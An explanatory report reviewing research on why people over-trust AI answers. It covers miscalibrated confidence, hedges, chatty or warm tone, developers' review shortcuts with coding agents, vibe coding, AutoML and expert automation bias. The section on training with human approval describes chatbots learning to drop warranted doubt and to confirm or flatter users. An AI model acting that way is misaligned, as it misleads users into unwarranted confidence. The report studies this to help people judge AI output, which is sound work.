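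In one experiment, unpaid participants without AI got 28% of the questions right and answered "I don't know" to 32%, which leaves about 40% wrong. With AI, they got 11% right and answered "I don't know" to 2%, so about 87% were wrong. Wrong answers therefore rose by 47 points, of which 30 correspond to the fall in "I don't know" answers and 17 to the fall in right ones. Participants were also much more confident with AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

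Financial incentives for accuracy helped a little. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. When the researchers repeated this rule before every question, participants with access to AI asked for its advice less often and got 16% right instead of 11%. They declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, but this was still far below the 41% that paid participants without AI declined. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as an AI summary does above search results. Unpaid participants who saw it declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% among those who saw no advice.

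Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions to make it fail. Under the payment rule, it made sense to answer whenever an answer seemed more likely to be right than wrong, and someone whose past experience with chatbots was good could reasonably expect that. That person's trust would be far too high for obscure film details, but it might suit most of what they normally ask. In Lee and See's terms, this is a failure of specificity, and the person is unlikely to notice it from the answer alone.

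The researchers have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. If they do, the change would be partly welcome, because many of the answers that replaced "I don't know" would be correct. The danger would be the wrong answers, which people would give more confidently than they would have without the advice.

### Scrutiny in real conversations

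In all these experiments, the researchers chose the questions and decided when the model would be wrong. Biswas and Lin (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026) instead analysed 489,283 exchanges from conversations that users had started for their own reasons. The exchanges came from two collections, one of chats that users had shared publicly and one of chats that users had agreed to give to researchers. A language model classified the user's reply to each answer. "Checking" meant asking for evidence or confirmation, "challenging" meant disputing the answer or offering a correction, and "accepting" meant simply carrying on.

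When users replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, they checked or challenged it in 28.7% of 368,644 exchanges. This rate isn't comparable with the rates at which laboratory participants rejected wrong advice, because Biswas and Lin did not measure whether the answers were right.

The true amount of scrutiny could be higher, because users who carried on may have looked the answer up elsewhere first. It could also be lower, because the analysis leaves out answers that got no reply and so misses people who believed an answer and closed the window. In a sample, one human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the classifier's labels for checking and challenging, but nobody measured how many cases the classifier missed.

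Scrutiny also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. About 14% of the conversations about technical help fell into this group, compared with 5% of those about writing. This may be because someone who tries a suggested fix for a computer often finds out at once whether it worked, while someone who asks for a better paragraph has no correct answer to compare it with. Biswas and Lin did not test this explanation, and people who ask for technical help may be more sceptical to begin with.

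Questioning one answer did not make users much more likely to question the next. When Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, their estimates of the change in likelihood ranged from about 3 percentage points lower to 8 points higher, depending on the method and the length of the conversations. Overall, users were 25.5 points more likely to question an answer after questioning the previous one than after accepting it, but most of that gap came from differences between conversations, some of which contained a lot of questioning throughout. The within-conversation result fits the behaviour of the students who resisted an adviser's false claims and then relied on it as much as before, although a user who questions an answer has not necessarily found an error.

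Much of the checking would not have given users ground-truth feedback. A user who asks a chatbot whether it is sure is consulting the same system that produced the answer. The answers also seldom gave users another way to check. A search for typical phrases found appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of answers, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Both figures are rough, since about a third of the apparent appeals to authority in a small sample were false matches, and the saved conversations had lost some of the sources that users originally saw.

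## How a model's way of answering changes trust

A user who can't check an answer can still judge it by how it is written, such as whether it gives a percentage, opens with "I'm not sure", or is long, friendly or flattering. People judge one another by such features, often with good reason, since a colleague who hesitates probably knows less. These features are a weaker guide to a model's answer because they also depend on how a company trained the model and what style a builder chose for it.

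### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

Some applications show a confidence figure with each output. The figures have good confidence calibration if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Confidence calibration is a property of the model, whereas calibrated trust concerns the person using it. Suppose two menu translation apps each translate 300 ingredients and show one of three confidence figures beside each translation.

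| Stated confidence | Translations | Right in app A | Right in app B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 55 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 65 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 70 |

App A is perfectly calibrated, while app B is overconfident by 5, 15 and 25 points. A common summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE), which weights the gap at each level by the share of answers given at that level:

ECE = sum over levels of (share of answers at the level) × |average confidence − accuracy|

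App A has an error of 0 and app B an error of 15 percentage points.

Suppose the traveller relies on a translation only when the figure is 95%. Of every 100 translations she relies on, 5 are wrong with app A and 30 are wrong with app B. Without app B's figures, she might have asked the waiter about any dish that worried her, so the figures have made her trust less warranted by giving her a reason not to ask. An underconfident figure would lead her to turn down food that she could safely eat.

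Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful confidence score. A translation app that is right 80% of the time and shows "80%" beside every translation is perfectly calibrated, but the score doesn't help users tell the right translations from the wrong ones. Researchers measure this separately, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

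Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), tested how people respond when stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a trial run had solved about 26% without help. On 8 puzzles, right advice came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence. On 7 puzzles these labels were reversed, and the other 5 carried medium confidence.

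Advice with fitting labels raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23), compared with 2 points (0 to 4) for advice with reversed labels.

Fregosi and colleagues also measured the two kinds of error as odds ratios, where 1 means that the error was as common as the correct response. Among participants who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, the ratio for giving up the right answer was 0.14 if the advice carried low confidence and 0.46 if it carried high confidence. Among those who started with a wrong answer and then saw right advice, the ratio for rejecting the advice was 6.29 if it carried low confidence and 0.54 if it carried high confidence. Most of this second group therefore rejected correct advice when it carried low confidence.

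An ordinary calibrated model would probably produce a gain of less than 20 points. On those 8 puzzles, all the high-confidence answers were right and all the low-confidence ones were wrong, whereas even a perfectly calibrated real model gets some of its confident answers wrong. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so part of the difference between 20 and 2 points may come from the puzzles.

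Participants also rated the usefulness of the advice from 1 to 4, giving high-confidence advice an average of 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. But advice with fitting confidence labels scored only slightly higher than advice with reversed labels (2.21 and 2.09). A developer who relied on user ratings would learn more about how confident the advice sounded than about whether the confidence was justified.

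### Noticing miscalibration

Users could protect themselves from a misleading confidence figure if they noticed that it was wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each participant gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and answered again. People were right about 65% of the time on their own. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

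After ten practice photographs without feedback, participants said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, overconfident or about right. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem, and most of the others thought the confidence was appropriate. In the 30 photographs that followed, the calibrated AI raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5. All three gave equally accurate advice, so the miscalibrated confidence figures reduced the gain by about 5 points.

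A second experiment gave another 126 people much more help. Before the practice round, the researchers told participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They then showed the correct answer after each practice photograph and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. About three-quarters of the participants with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem.

This did not significantly improve their results. Participants with the overconfident AI followed its wrong advice less often than their counterparts in the first experiment had, but they also rejected its right advice more often. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 in the first experiment. They had lost trust in the AI's suggestions as well as in its percentages, although the suggestions were as accurate as before. The sensible response would have been to subtract about 10 points from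 each percentage and otherwise treat the AI's advice as before.

Understandably, few people noticed the problem unaided. The AI's average confidence of 80% over ten photographs implied eight right answers, and it gave seven. Even someone who saw every correct answer would have had to notice a difference of one, and participants in the first experiment were not shown any correct answers.

### What readers infer from the wording

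Most chatbots don't give their confidence as a percentage, so readers have to infer it from the wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on its opening phrase. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". It was still 68% for "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular degree of certainty.

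*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's confidence in its answers with how likely people think those answers are to be right. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the researchers used these to calculate the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which they call its confidence. Participants did not see this figure. They read the model's answer with its usual explanation and estimated how likely it was to be right. The 301 participants in the two main experiments each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o.

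The models' internal confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. People who read the models' explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the models got only about half to two-thirds right. Someone who expected the accuracy of an everyday chatbot would have overestimated them for that reason alone. But the choice of questions can't explain why people had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. The models had usable information about this that their explanations didn't convey.

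In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation included "I am somewhat sure" rather than "I am not sure", and more confident still when it included "I am sure". With GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and a degree of certainty. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

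The length of the explanations may have misled these readers because they knew too little about the subject to check them. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. A physicist may spot a false step in a 115-word explanation of colliding carts, but to other readers a longer explanation mainly looks like a sign of more knowledge.

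Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal probability. From the second experiment, they kept only the judgements in which an unsure phrase happened to accompany a low probability, or a sure phrase a high one. In these cases, readers' confidence matched the models' accuracy more closely, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are old, but the finding about readers may well hold for newer ones, since people would still need the wording to learn what the model's probabilities indicate.

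### Hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 404 people on hedges, phrases that soften a claim. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look up anything they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were right. One of these three groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often each group answered correctly.

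| Group | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with general hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy by about 9 points, while the smaller gain from general hedges could be due to chance. Over-reliance, meaning agreement with the AI's wrong answers, fell from 67% without hedges to 52% with first-person ones. Each question had only two answers, and 35% of people without AI reached the same wrong answer. Nearly all of the people without AI searched the internet, compared with about a fifth of those who saw the unhedged answers.

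Participants seem to have interpreted the two hedges differently. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the other group, which more often cited conflicting information or a hard question. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so whether an answer was hedged was unrelated to whether it was right. Hedging helped because it made people more careful with a system that was wrong half the time. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered users' accuracy by about 4 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, random hedging would stop being useful once the AI was right more than roughly 70% of the time. The estimates are imprecise, but the same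 reasoning applies to any accurate model. Unless its hedges fall mainly on its wrong answers, they will cause more user errors than they prevent.

Later research suggests that hedges are less dependable. Biswas and Lin found that users in real conversations replied to answers containing uncertain language in almost the same way as to other answers. After a hedged answer, the ratio of users who asked for evidence or confirmation to users who carried on was 10% higher, and the ratio of users who disputed the answer to users who carried on was 4% higher. These are correlations, and models may hedge more on questions that users would have queried anyway. Hedges may also be too common to direct users to the few answers that need checking. Uncertain language appeared in 62% of the answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot.

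An application can also mark uncertainty inside an answer, such as by highlighting doubtful words, which could help a traveller see which ingredient to ask about. But in an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking uncertainty in each relation that an answer asserted did not raise agreement, but people clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the markings as a check already done for them. A single uncertainty mark for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, but word-by-word marking did not.

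### Conversational tone

The tone of an answer affects whether people believe it, even though tone is not evidence that the answer is right. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify*, a preregistered study of 477 people. (This is Maggie Liao, not the Liao who wrote about trustworthiness cues.) Participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose one prompt from a set, received an answer containing false information, and rated its credibility. The assistant was either highly conversational or much less so.

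People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to a weakening of the "negative machine heuristic", the common assumption that machines are mechanical and lack intuition or feeling. A chatty assistant seems less like a machine, so people are less inclined to judge it as one.

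The experiment also varied how people could check the answer. One group could not check it, and another saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third had to click a verification button to continue, and a fourth could click one if they wished. The button let them check whether evidence supported the answer. The icon alone did not reduce trust. People who clicked a button found the false information less credible, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked.

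Those who clicked voluntarily may have been more sceptical from the start, so the compulsory button better tests whether checking changes minds. A larger limitation is that the assistant's information was always false, so lower trust was always an improvement. The experiment can't show whether the button would also have reassured people about a true answer. Participants also had only one exchange and rated credibility instead of making a decision about their own health.

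In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with four options each, and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Half saw neutral answers. The others saw the same information with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

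When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version, after adjustment for differences such as prior trust. Warmth had no significant effect on people's accuracy. Both results are possible because someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. When the chatbot was right, the estimated effect of warmth on agreement was almost as large, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong, which harms them only when it is wrong.

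Letting participants look things up did not remove this effect, and warmth had no clear effect on whether they did so. Checking depended mainly on the person. Of the participants, 82 consulted sources other than AI on all six questions and 63 never did. People checked wrong answers about as often as right ones. A builder who adds a friendly tone can't rely on users to notice when they need to be more careful.

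### Training on approval

Agreement with the user can also raise trust without being evidence that the answer is right. Suppose the traveller types, "This dish has no peanuts, right?" and the app confirms it. The confirmation is useful only if the app would have contradicted her had she been wrong. If it tends to confirm whatever a user suggests, she has learned almost nothing but will probably feel more certain. She is also less likely to look further. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Elsweiler and colleagues in which people failed to check results that fitted their existing beliefs. Flattery may have a similar effect, and it was associated with more agreement in the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed.

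Companies may unintentionally encourage such answers when they train models on human approval. In the usual method, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The company then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores higher.

When a chatbot is trained on human ratings, the outcome depends on what the raters can check. Suppose one answer reads "This dish contains no nuts" and the other "Probably no nuts, but ask the kitchen". A rater who knows that the recipe varies will pick the second, but one who doesn't may prefer the first because it is clearer and sounds better informed. If many raters choose the first, the reward model learns to score certainty highly and the chatbot learns to leave out the doubt, so the raters' unwarranted trust affects the answers that millions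 of users read. Raters who enjoy agreement or praise would reward those in the same way.

Evidence supports several steps of this argument, though more of it concerns confidence than agreement. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), human raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct, and reward models tend to favour certainty over accuracy. Ordinary users show similar preferences. Fregosi and colleagues' participants rated confident advice as more useful, and Kim and colleagues' participants were less willing to use a system that hedged in the first person.

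The models' answers also fit the pattern. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models hedge little because they tend to prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness. It also cites a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Neither finding isolates training on approval as the cause, since models also learn their style from their initial training text. The 94% figure also comes from models that are now several generations old.

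Further training can also make a model's hedging match its actual uncertainty more closely. Eikema and colleagues, whom *Consistent but Miscalibrated* also cites, developed a training method that did this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests changing the reward to account for unwarranted certainty. To do that, a company needs either known correct answers or raters with enough domain knowledge to recognise a wrong one.

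## How builders without domain knowledge come to over-trust a model

People who build applications on a chatbot may not know the field that the application serves, such as medicine, or the technology behind it, such as a programming language. Either gap makes it hard to tell a correct output from one that only looks correct. The people who rate the chatbot's answers during training may have the same problem.

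### Testing on familiar questions

Suppose a programmer with no medical training builds a tool that summarises drug interactions. Users type in their medicines, and a language model writes a paragraph about whether it is safe to take them together. Before releasing the tool, he wants to know whether those paragraphs are right.

He first needs to know what a serious error looks like. Suppose he enters simvastatin, a common cholesterol drug, and clarithromycin, an antibiotic. The tool replies that the combination may cause muscle pain and that patients should watch for symptoms. This seems to him like a sensible warning. A pharmacist would see a dangerous mistake, because clarithromycin can raise simvastatin in the blood to levels that break down muscle tissue, and patients should not take the two together. Muscle pain is a possible effect, so the programmer could look it up and conclude that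 the tool was right, without knowing that he should check how severe the warning is.

He also needs hard test questions. He writes 40 whose answers he already knows, such as whether it is safe to mix alcohol with sleeping pills. He knows these answers because people often write about them. The model learned from much of the same writing, so it probably handles these questions best. A pharmacist would look for questions the tool might get wrong. She might ask about azithromycin, a related antibiotic that affects simvastatin much less, to see whether the tool can tell the two antibiotics apart.

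Suppose the tool is right about 98% of well-known combinations but only 75% of lesser-known ones, and that 30% of users' questions are about the well-known ones. The programmer will measure an accuracy of about 98% in his test, while users will get right answers only about 82% of the time. If a new version of the model got half of the lesser-known combinations wrong, users' accuracy would fall to about 64%, but his test result would stay the same. His trust in the tool's answers about lesser-known combinations is therefore unwarranted by the causal test.

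Finally, he needs correct answers to check the tool's answers against. He could generate hundreds of random combinations, but he wouldn't know which results were right. A reference database would help, though he would still have to judge whether a paragraph about watching for symptoms agrees with an entry that rules the combination out. Without a reference, he can judge only whether a paragraph is clear, consistent and written the way doctors write. He then ends up treating plausible answers as correct, although language models can write plausibly even when they are wrong.

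*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) similarly argues that users who don't know how a field verifies its claims have little means of assessing a language model's advice, because the model writes about many fields in the same voice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* borrows the phrase "illusion of universal competence" for the impression that a general-purpose model can create. Programmers are especially open to this illusion because they have probably seen the model write good code, which they can judge.

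His own skill may also mislead him. During testing he notices crashes, slow replies and untidy layouts, and he fixes them. These repairs improve the tool and raise his opinion of it, but they don't change its answers about simvastatin. Users may not correct him either. Someone whose muscles ache three weeks later may blame the gym, and has no particular reason to write to him.

### Experienced developers in unfamiliar territory

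Professional developers can end up in a similar position with code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about their use of coding agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out programming work, running commands and changing files themselves. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

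The developers described four forms of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, they set limits on it, such as a list of things it must never delete, or wrote standing instructions about the project. They then planned the work with the agent, often splitting it into small pieces they could test separately. They could watch the agent as it worked, but they rarely did. They talked mostly about reviewing the result afterwards, by reading the changed code, running tests and asking for corrections. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly what the code did. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on prototypes.

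Reviewing was hard work. The agents produced a lot of code, and the developers understood it less well than code they had written themselves. Each correction could also change other parts of the program, so they had to review it all again. They coped by taking four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
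- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted agents when they were working with something unfamiliar.

One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests were good enough. Several developers recognised that the tests may not cover what goes wrong.

The last shortcut most concerns domain knowledge. One developer sometimes had to review code that used a library (a collection of ready-made code) she had never worked with. In those cases, she said, "I usually will have to trust the model." This may be reliance more than trust, since she seems to have felt she had no choice. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if their results were similar, although two models can make the same mistake.

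The clearest case is a developer who shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said that he was no judge of Go but that the feature worked, and added, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." He did more checking than most of the others described, but he had not yet learned which errors are typical in Go.

He had been programming for more than ten years, and much of that experience would have carried over because the logic of a program looks similar in many languages. But some errors are particular to Go. A Go function that can fail usually returns an error value along with its result, and if the code ignores that value, the program keeps running. In Python, a failure normally stops the program unless the code handles it. A Python programmer could therefore read a line of Go that discards an error and not notice that anything is missing.

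Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can fully inspect. That is fair to the developers, who had deadlines, but the interviews can't show whether the adaptations were good, because nobody checked whether the code the developers trusted was correct. The sample is also narrow. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and in production software the participants mostly gave agents small tasks that took about a minute. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, establish that experienced developers sometimes trust code they can't judge, but not how often.

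### Experience and vibe coding

People with no programming background can now build software by vibe coding, which means describing the software to an AI model and accepting the code after reading little or none of it. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe surveyed 162 vibe coders for *From Prompting to Verification* (2026). A third had no training in programming, a third were novices and a third were professional developers. Respondents rated statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The table gives the median ratings for shortened versions of four of the statements.

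| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I trust code that I don't fully understand | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| After an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, and any difference in how much they trusted code they didn't understand could be due to chance. But when something went wrong, non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the model to try again and to give up because they couldn't follow the code. About 45% of professionals said they always checked code before using it, and the only people who said they never did were non-developers.

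Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception-action gap", in which people at every level know that the code has faults but only some can find them. This gap suggests that general warnings about AI errors will do little to help inexperienced builders. They may already agree that generated code often hides problems, but that doesn't tell them which line to check.

The difference between the groups disappeared once the analysis accounted for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it and how much they coded without it. With each step up the scale of hours spent coding without it, the odds of checking more often rose by about 15%. Nearly half of the non-developers never coded without it. Regularly writing code may therefore help people check it, although people who like to check code may also be more inclined to write their own.

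The survey relies on self-reports, and professionals may have overstated how carefully they work. Even accurate answers would show only how often people check, not whether they can recognise an error. The Go developer could truthfully have said that he always checked the code, and so could the programmer with the drug tool, whose problem lies in the medical content rather than the code.

### Knowing the field but not the technology

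A marketing manager who asks an AI model to analyse sales data is in the opposite position, because she knows the business but can't read the code or assess the statistics. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested how well such people can find an AI's mistakes. Ten marketing and sales professionals were given eight analyses of data from a fictional television company. A language model had written and run the code for each analysis, and participants read a plain-language account of the methods and results.

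Virk and Liu tried to make participants suspicious of the AI. They included a highlighted note with every task saying that the AI often made mistakes, and they paid the three people who did best a $6 bonus on top of their $8 payment. The ten participants still didn't catch any of the flaws consistently, and each missed some that could have led to bad decisions.

Noticing many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. One analysis of sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, and most of the marketing professionals didn't notice. Another analysis, meant to find the best way to increase sales, covered only what the company had done before. It left out options such as spending more on advertising than the company ever had, and nobody objected. When the AI was asked about prices between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, half of the participants noticed.

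A second survey, with 18 people, split the accounts into separate steps. Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing analysis in this form spotted the problem. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine did, perhaps because the technical details distracted them. The alternatives seemed to help with some other tasks, but the groups are too small for firm conclusions.

Participants tended to catch mistakes in an account but overlook what it left out. They knew that holidays affect sales but didn't apply this knowledge to an unfamiliar statistical argument. This complicates the obvious remedy of asking an expert to review the application. If the programmer gave a pharmacist a description of how his drug tool works, she might approve it for much the same reasons he did. She would be more likely to find the simvastatin error if he showed her the summaries that patients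 will read.

### Automated machine learning

Researchers were studying similar problems in automated machine learning before chatbots became common. This software takes a table of data, tries many ways of learning from it, and returns the models that predict best. It lets people build a predictive model without knowing how to choose or adjust one, so they have to decide whether to trust a model whose construction they did not control.

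Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in AutoML*, studied what makes people willing to use a model built by an automated tool. They showed 20 students with some machine learning experience screenshots from a commercial tool that had produced four models for approving loans. After seeing the tool's standard display, 17 of the 20 said they would not use any of the models in practice. The students also saw a version with one extra feature, either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the tool had constructed new variables from it. With that version, 16 said they would use one. Their average trust in the tool was 3.2 out of 5 with the standard display and 4.1 with the extra feature.

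The pictures gave the students more information about the models but did not make the models any better. The extra trust could still be warranted if a worrying chart would have made the students trust a model less, but Drozdal and colleagues did not test this with a faulty model. When the students ranked 27 pieces of information by their importance for trust, they put how the tool constructed new variables 25th. Yet nine of the ten who saw the diagram of that process would have used a model, compared with seven of the ten who saw the charts. The sight of a detailed diagram may have reassured some of them more than anything they learned from it.

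Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, point out that these participants were students working on a hypothetical task. Nobody would lose money on the loans. Xin and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had used automated machine learning in their work, and concluded that it still needed human developers, partly because their knowledge of the field made up for gaps in the software.

Explanations of a model may help novices least, although novices need them most. In *XAutoML* (2022), Zöller and colleagues built an interactive display that lets users inspect the models and how the software found them. They tested it on 36 people, from novices to experts. Participants' average trust in the models rose from 2.77 out of 5 after they saw the usual output to 4.00 after they used the display, although the data and the models were the same. Everyone saw the display second, so some of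 the increase may have come from growing familiarity. *Position* (Lindauer, Karl and colleagues, 2024) reports, without figures, that users in this research who knew little about machine learning tended to overestimate how well they understood a model. A novice can follow every chart in a display without recognizing which ones show a problem.

### Whether expertise protects

Earlier research partly supports the idea that domain knowledge protects people from over-trusting AI. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), novices tend to over-rely on AI advice and experts tend to under-rely on it. In research by Logg and colleagues, professional forecasters gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and their forecasts suffered. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that people with more professional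 experience relied on the advice less, and warns that they may also underuse it when it is accurate.

But experts may rely less on a model without being better at telling when it is wrong, and an expert who ignores every answer also misses the benefit of the correct ones. Some of this research also lets people rate their own expertise, and people who are confident in their own judgement could rely less on a model whether or not that judgement is good.

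Experts over-rely on machines too. Automation bias is the tendency to depend too heavily on automated outputs and discount contrary information, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military, which explained over-reliance as a problem of attention. Knowledge alone can't prevent that, since an expert who could recognise an error may still miss it when she isn't looking for one.

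There is less evidence for the reverse, that novices are more cautious. Drozdal and colleagues found that students who had never used automated machine learning trusted the tool less than those who had, but the difference could be due to chance. Lindauer and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a study by Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, in which people with more technical expertise tended to want less automation.

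Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether experience helps people tell correct AI output from incorrect output, in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed each of 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion about its result, and asked whether the assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code that reports an error if the program doesn't meet a stated condition.

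Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases. One function returned the items two lists share, without repeats. Its incorrect assertion failed whenever the first list contained a shared item twice. Only 10% of the participants who saw that assertion noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it.

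Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill or practice at writing assertions made people more accurate. This analysis was exploratory, and 86 people may be too few to detect a modest benefit. Everyone in the experiment could read Python, so it can't show how much worse people who can't read it would do. The result suggests that once people know the basics, more years of experience don't reliably help them spot this sort of error.

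How people reasoned may matter more. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten other developers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. Some compared an assertion with the function's description, condition by condition. Others worked through an example or looked for an input that would make the assertion fail. In 12 of the 50 cases, the developer could read the code but still relied at least partly on a feeling that the assertion seemed right or wrong. Seven of those 12 judgements were mistaken, compared with 4 of the other 38. Intuition may not have caused the mistakes, since developers may have relied on it because those cases were harder.

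These results suggest that the most useful knowledge is quite specific. It includes knowing what a correct output must contain, which would help builders notice the kind of omissions that Virk and Liu's participants overlooked, and being able to think of cases that would expose an error. Lindauer and colleagues give another example, the specialist who suspects a fault because a model performs too well. This is an inference, because none of these studies directly compared different kinds of knowledge.

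A pharmacist who reads a few of the drug tool's summaries and finds them sensible may therefore not be much safer than the programmer. She would do better to check each summary for the severity of the interaction and the right advice, and to try pairs of similar drugs that the model might confuse. But she might not think to enter nine medicines at once, and so miss that the software silently drops the ninth, a fault the programmer would probably find in an afternoon.

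## Why bias in training data goes unnoticed

Training-data bias is harder to notice than an error in a single output, because it is a pattern across many outputs, each of which may look reasonable. A pharmacist can recognise a wrong drug summary when she reads it. But if a hiring model ranks one woman below one man, a recruiter can think of good reasons for the ranking. She would have to compare hundreds of rankings to see that the model tends to rank women below equally able men.

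### How bias gets into the data

If a company builds that hiring model from its own employee records, the sample may be skewed. If nine in ten of those employees came straight from university, the model has few examples of people who changed careers, so it may judge them badly.

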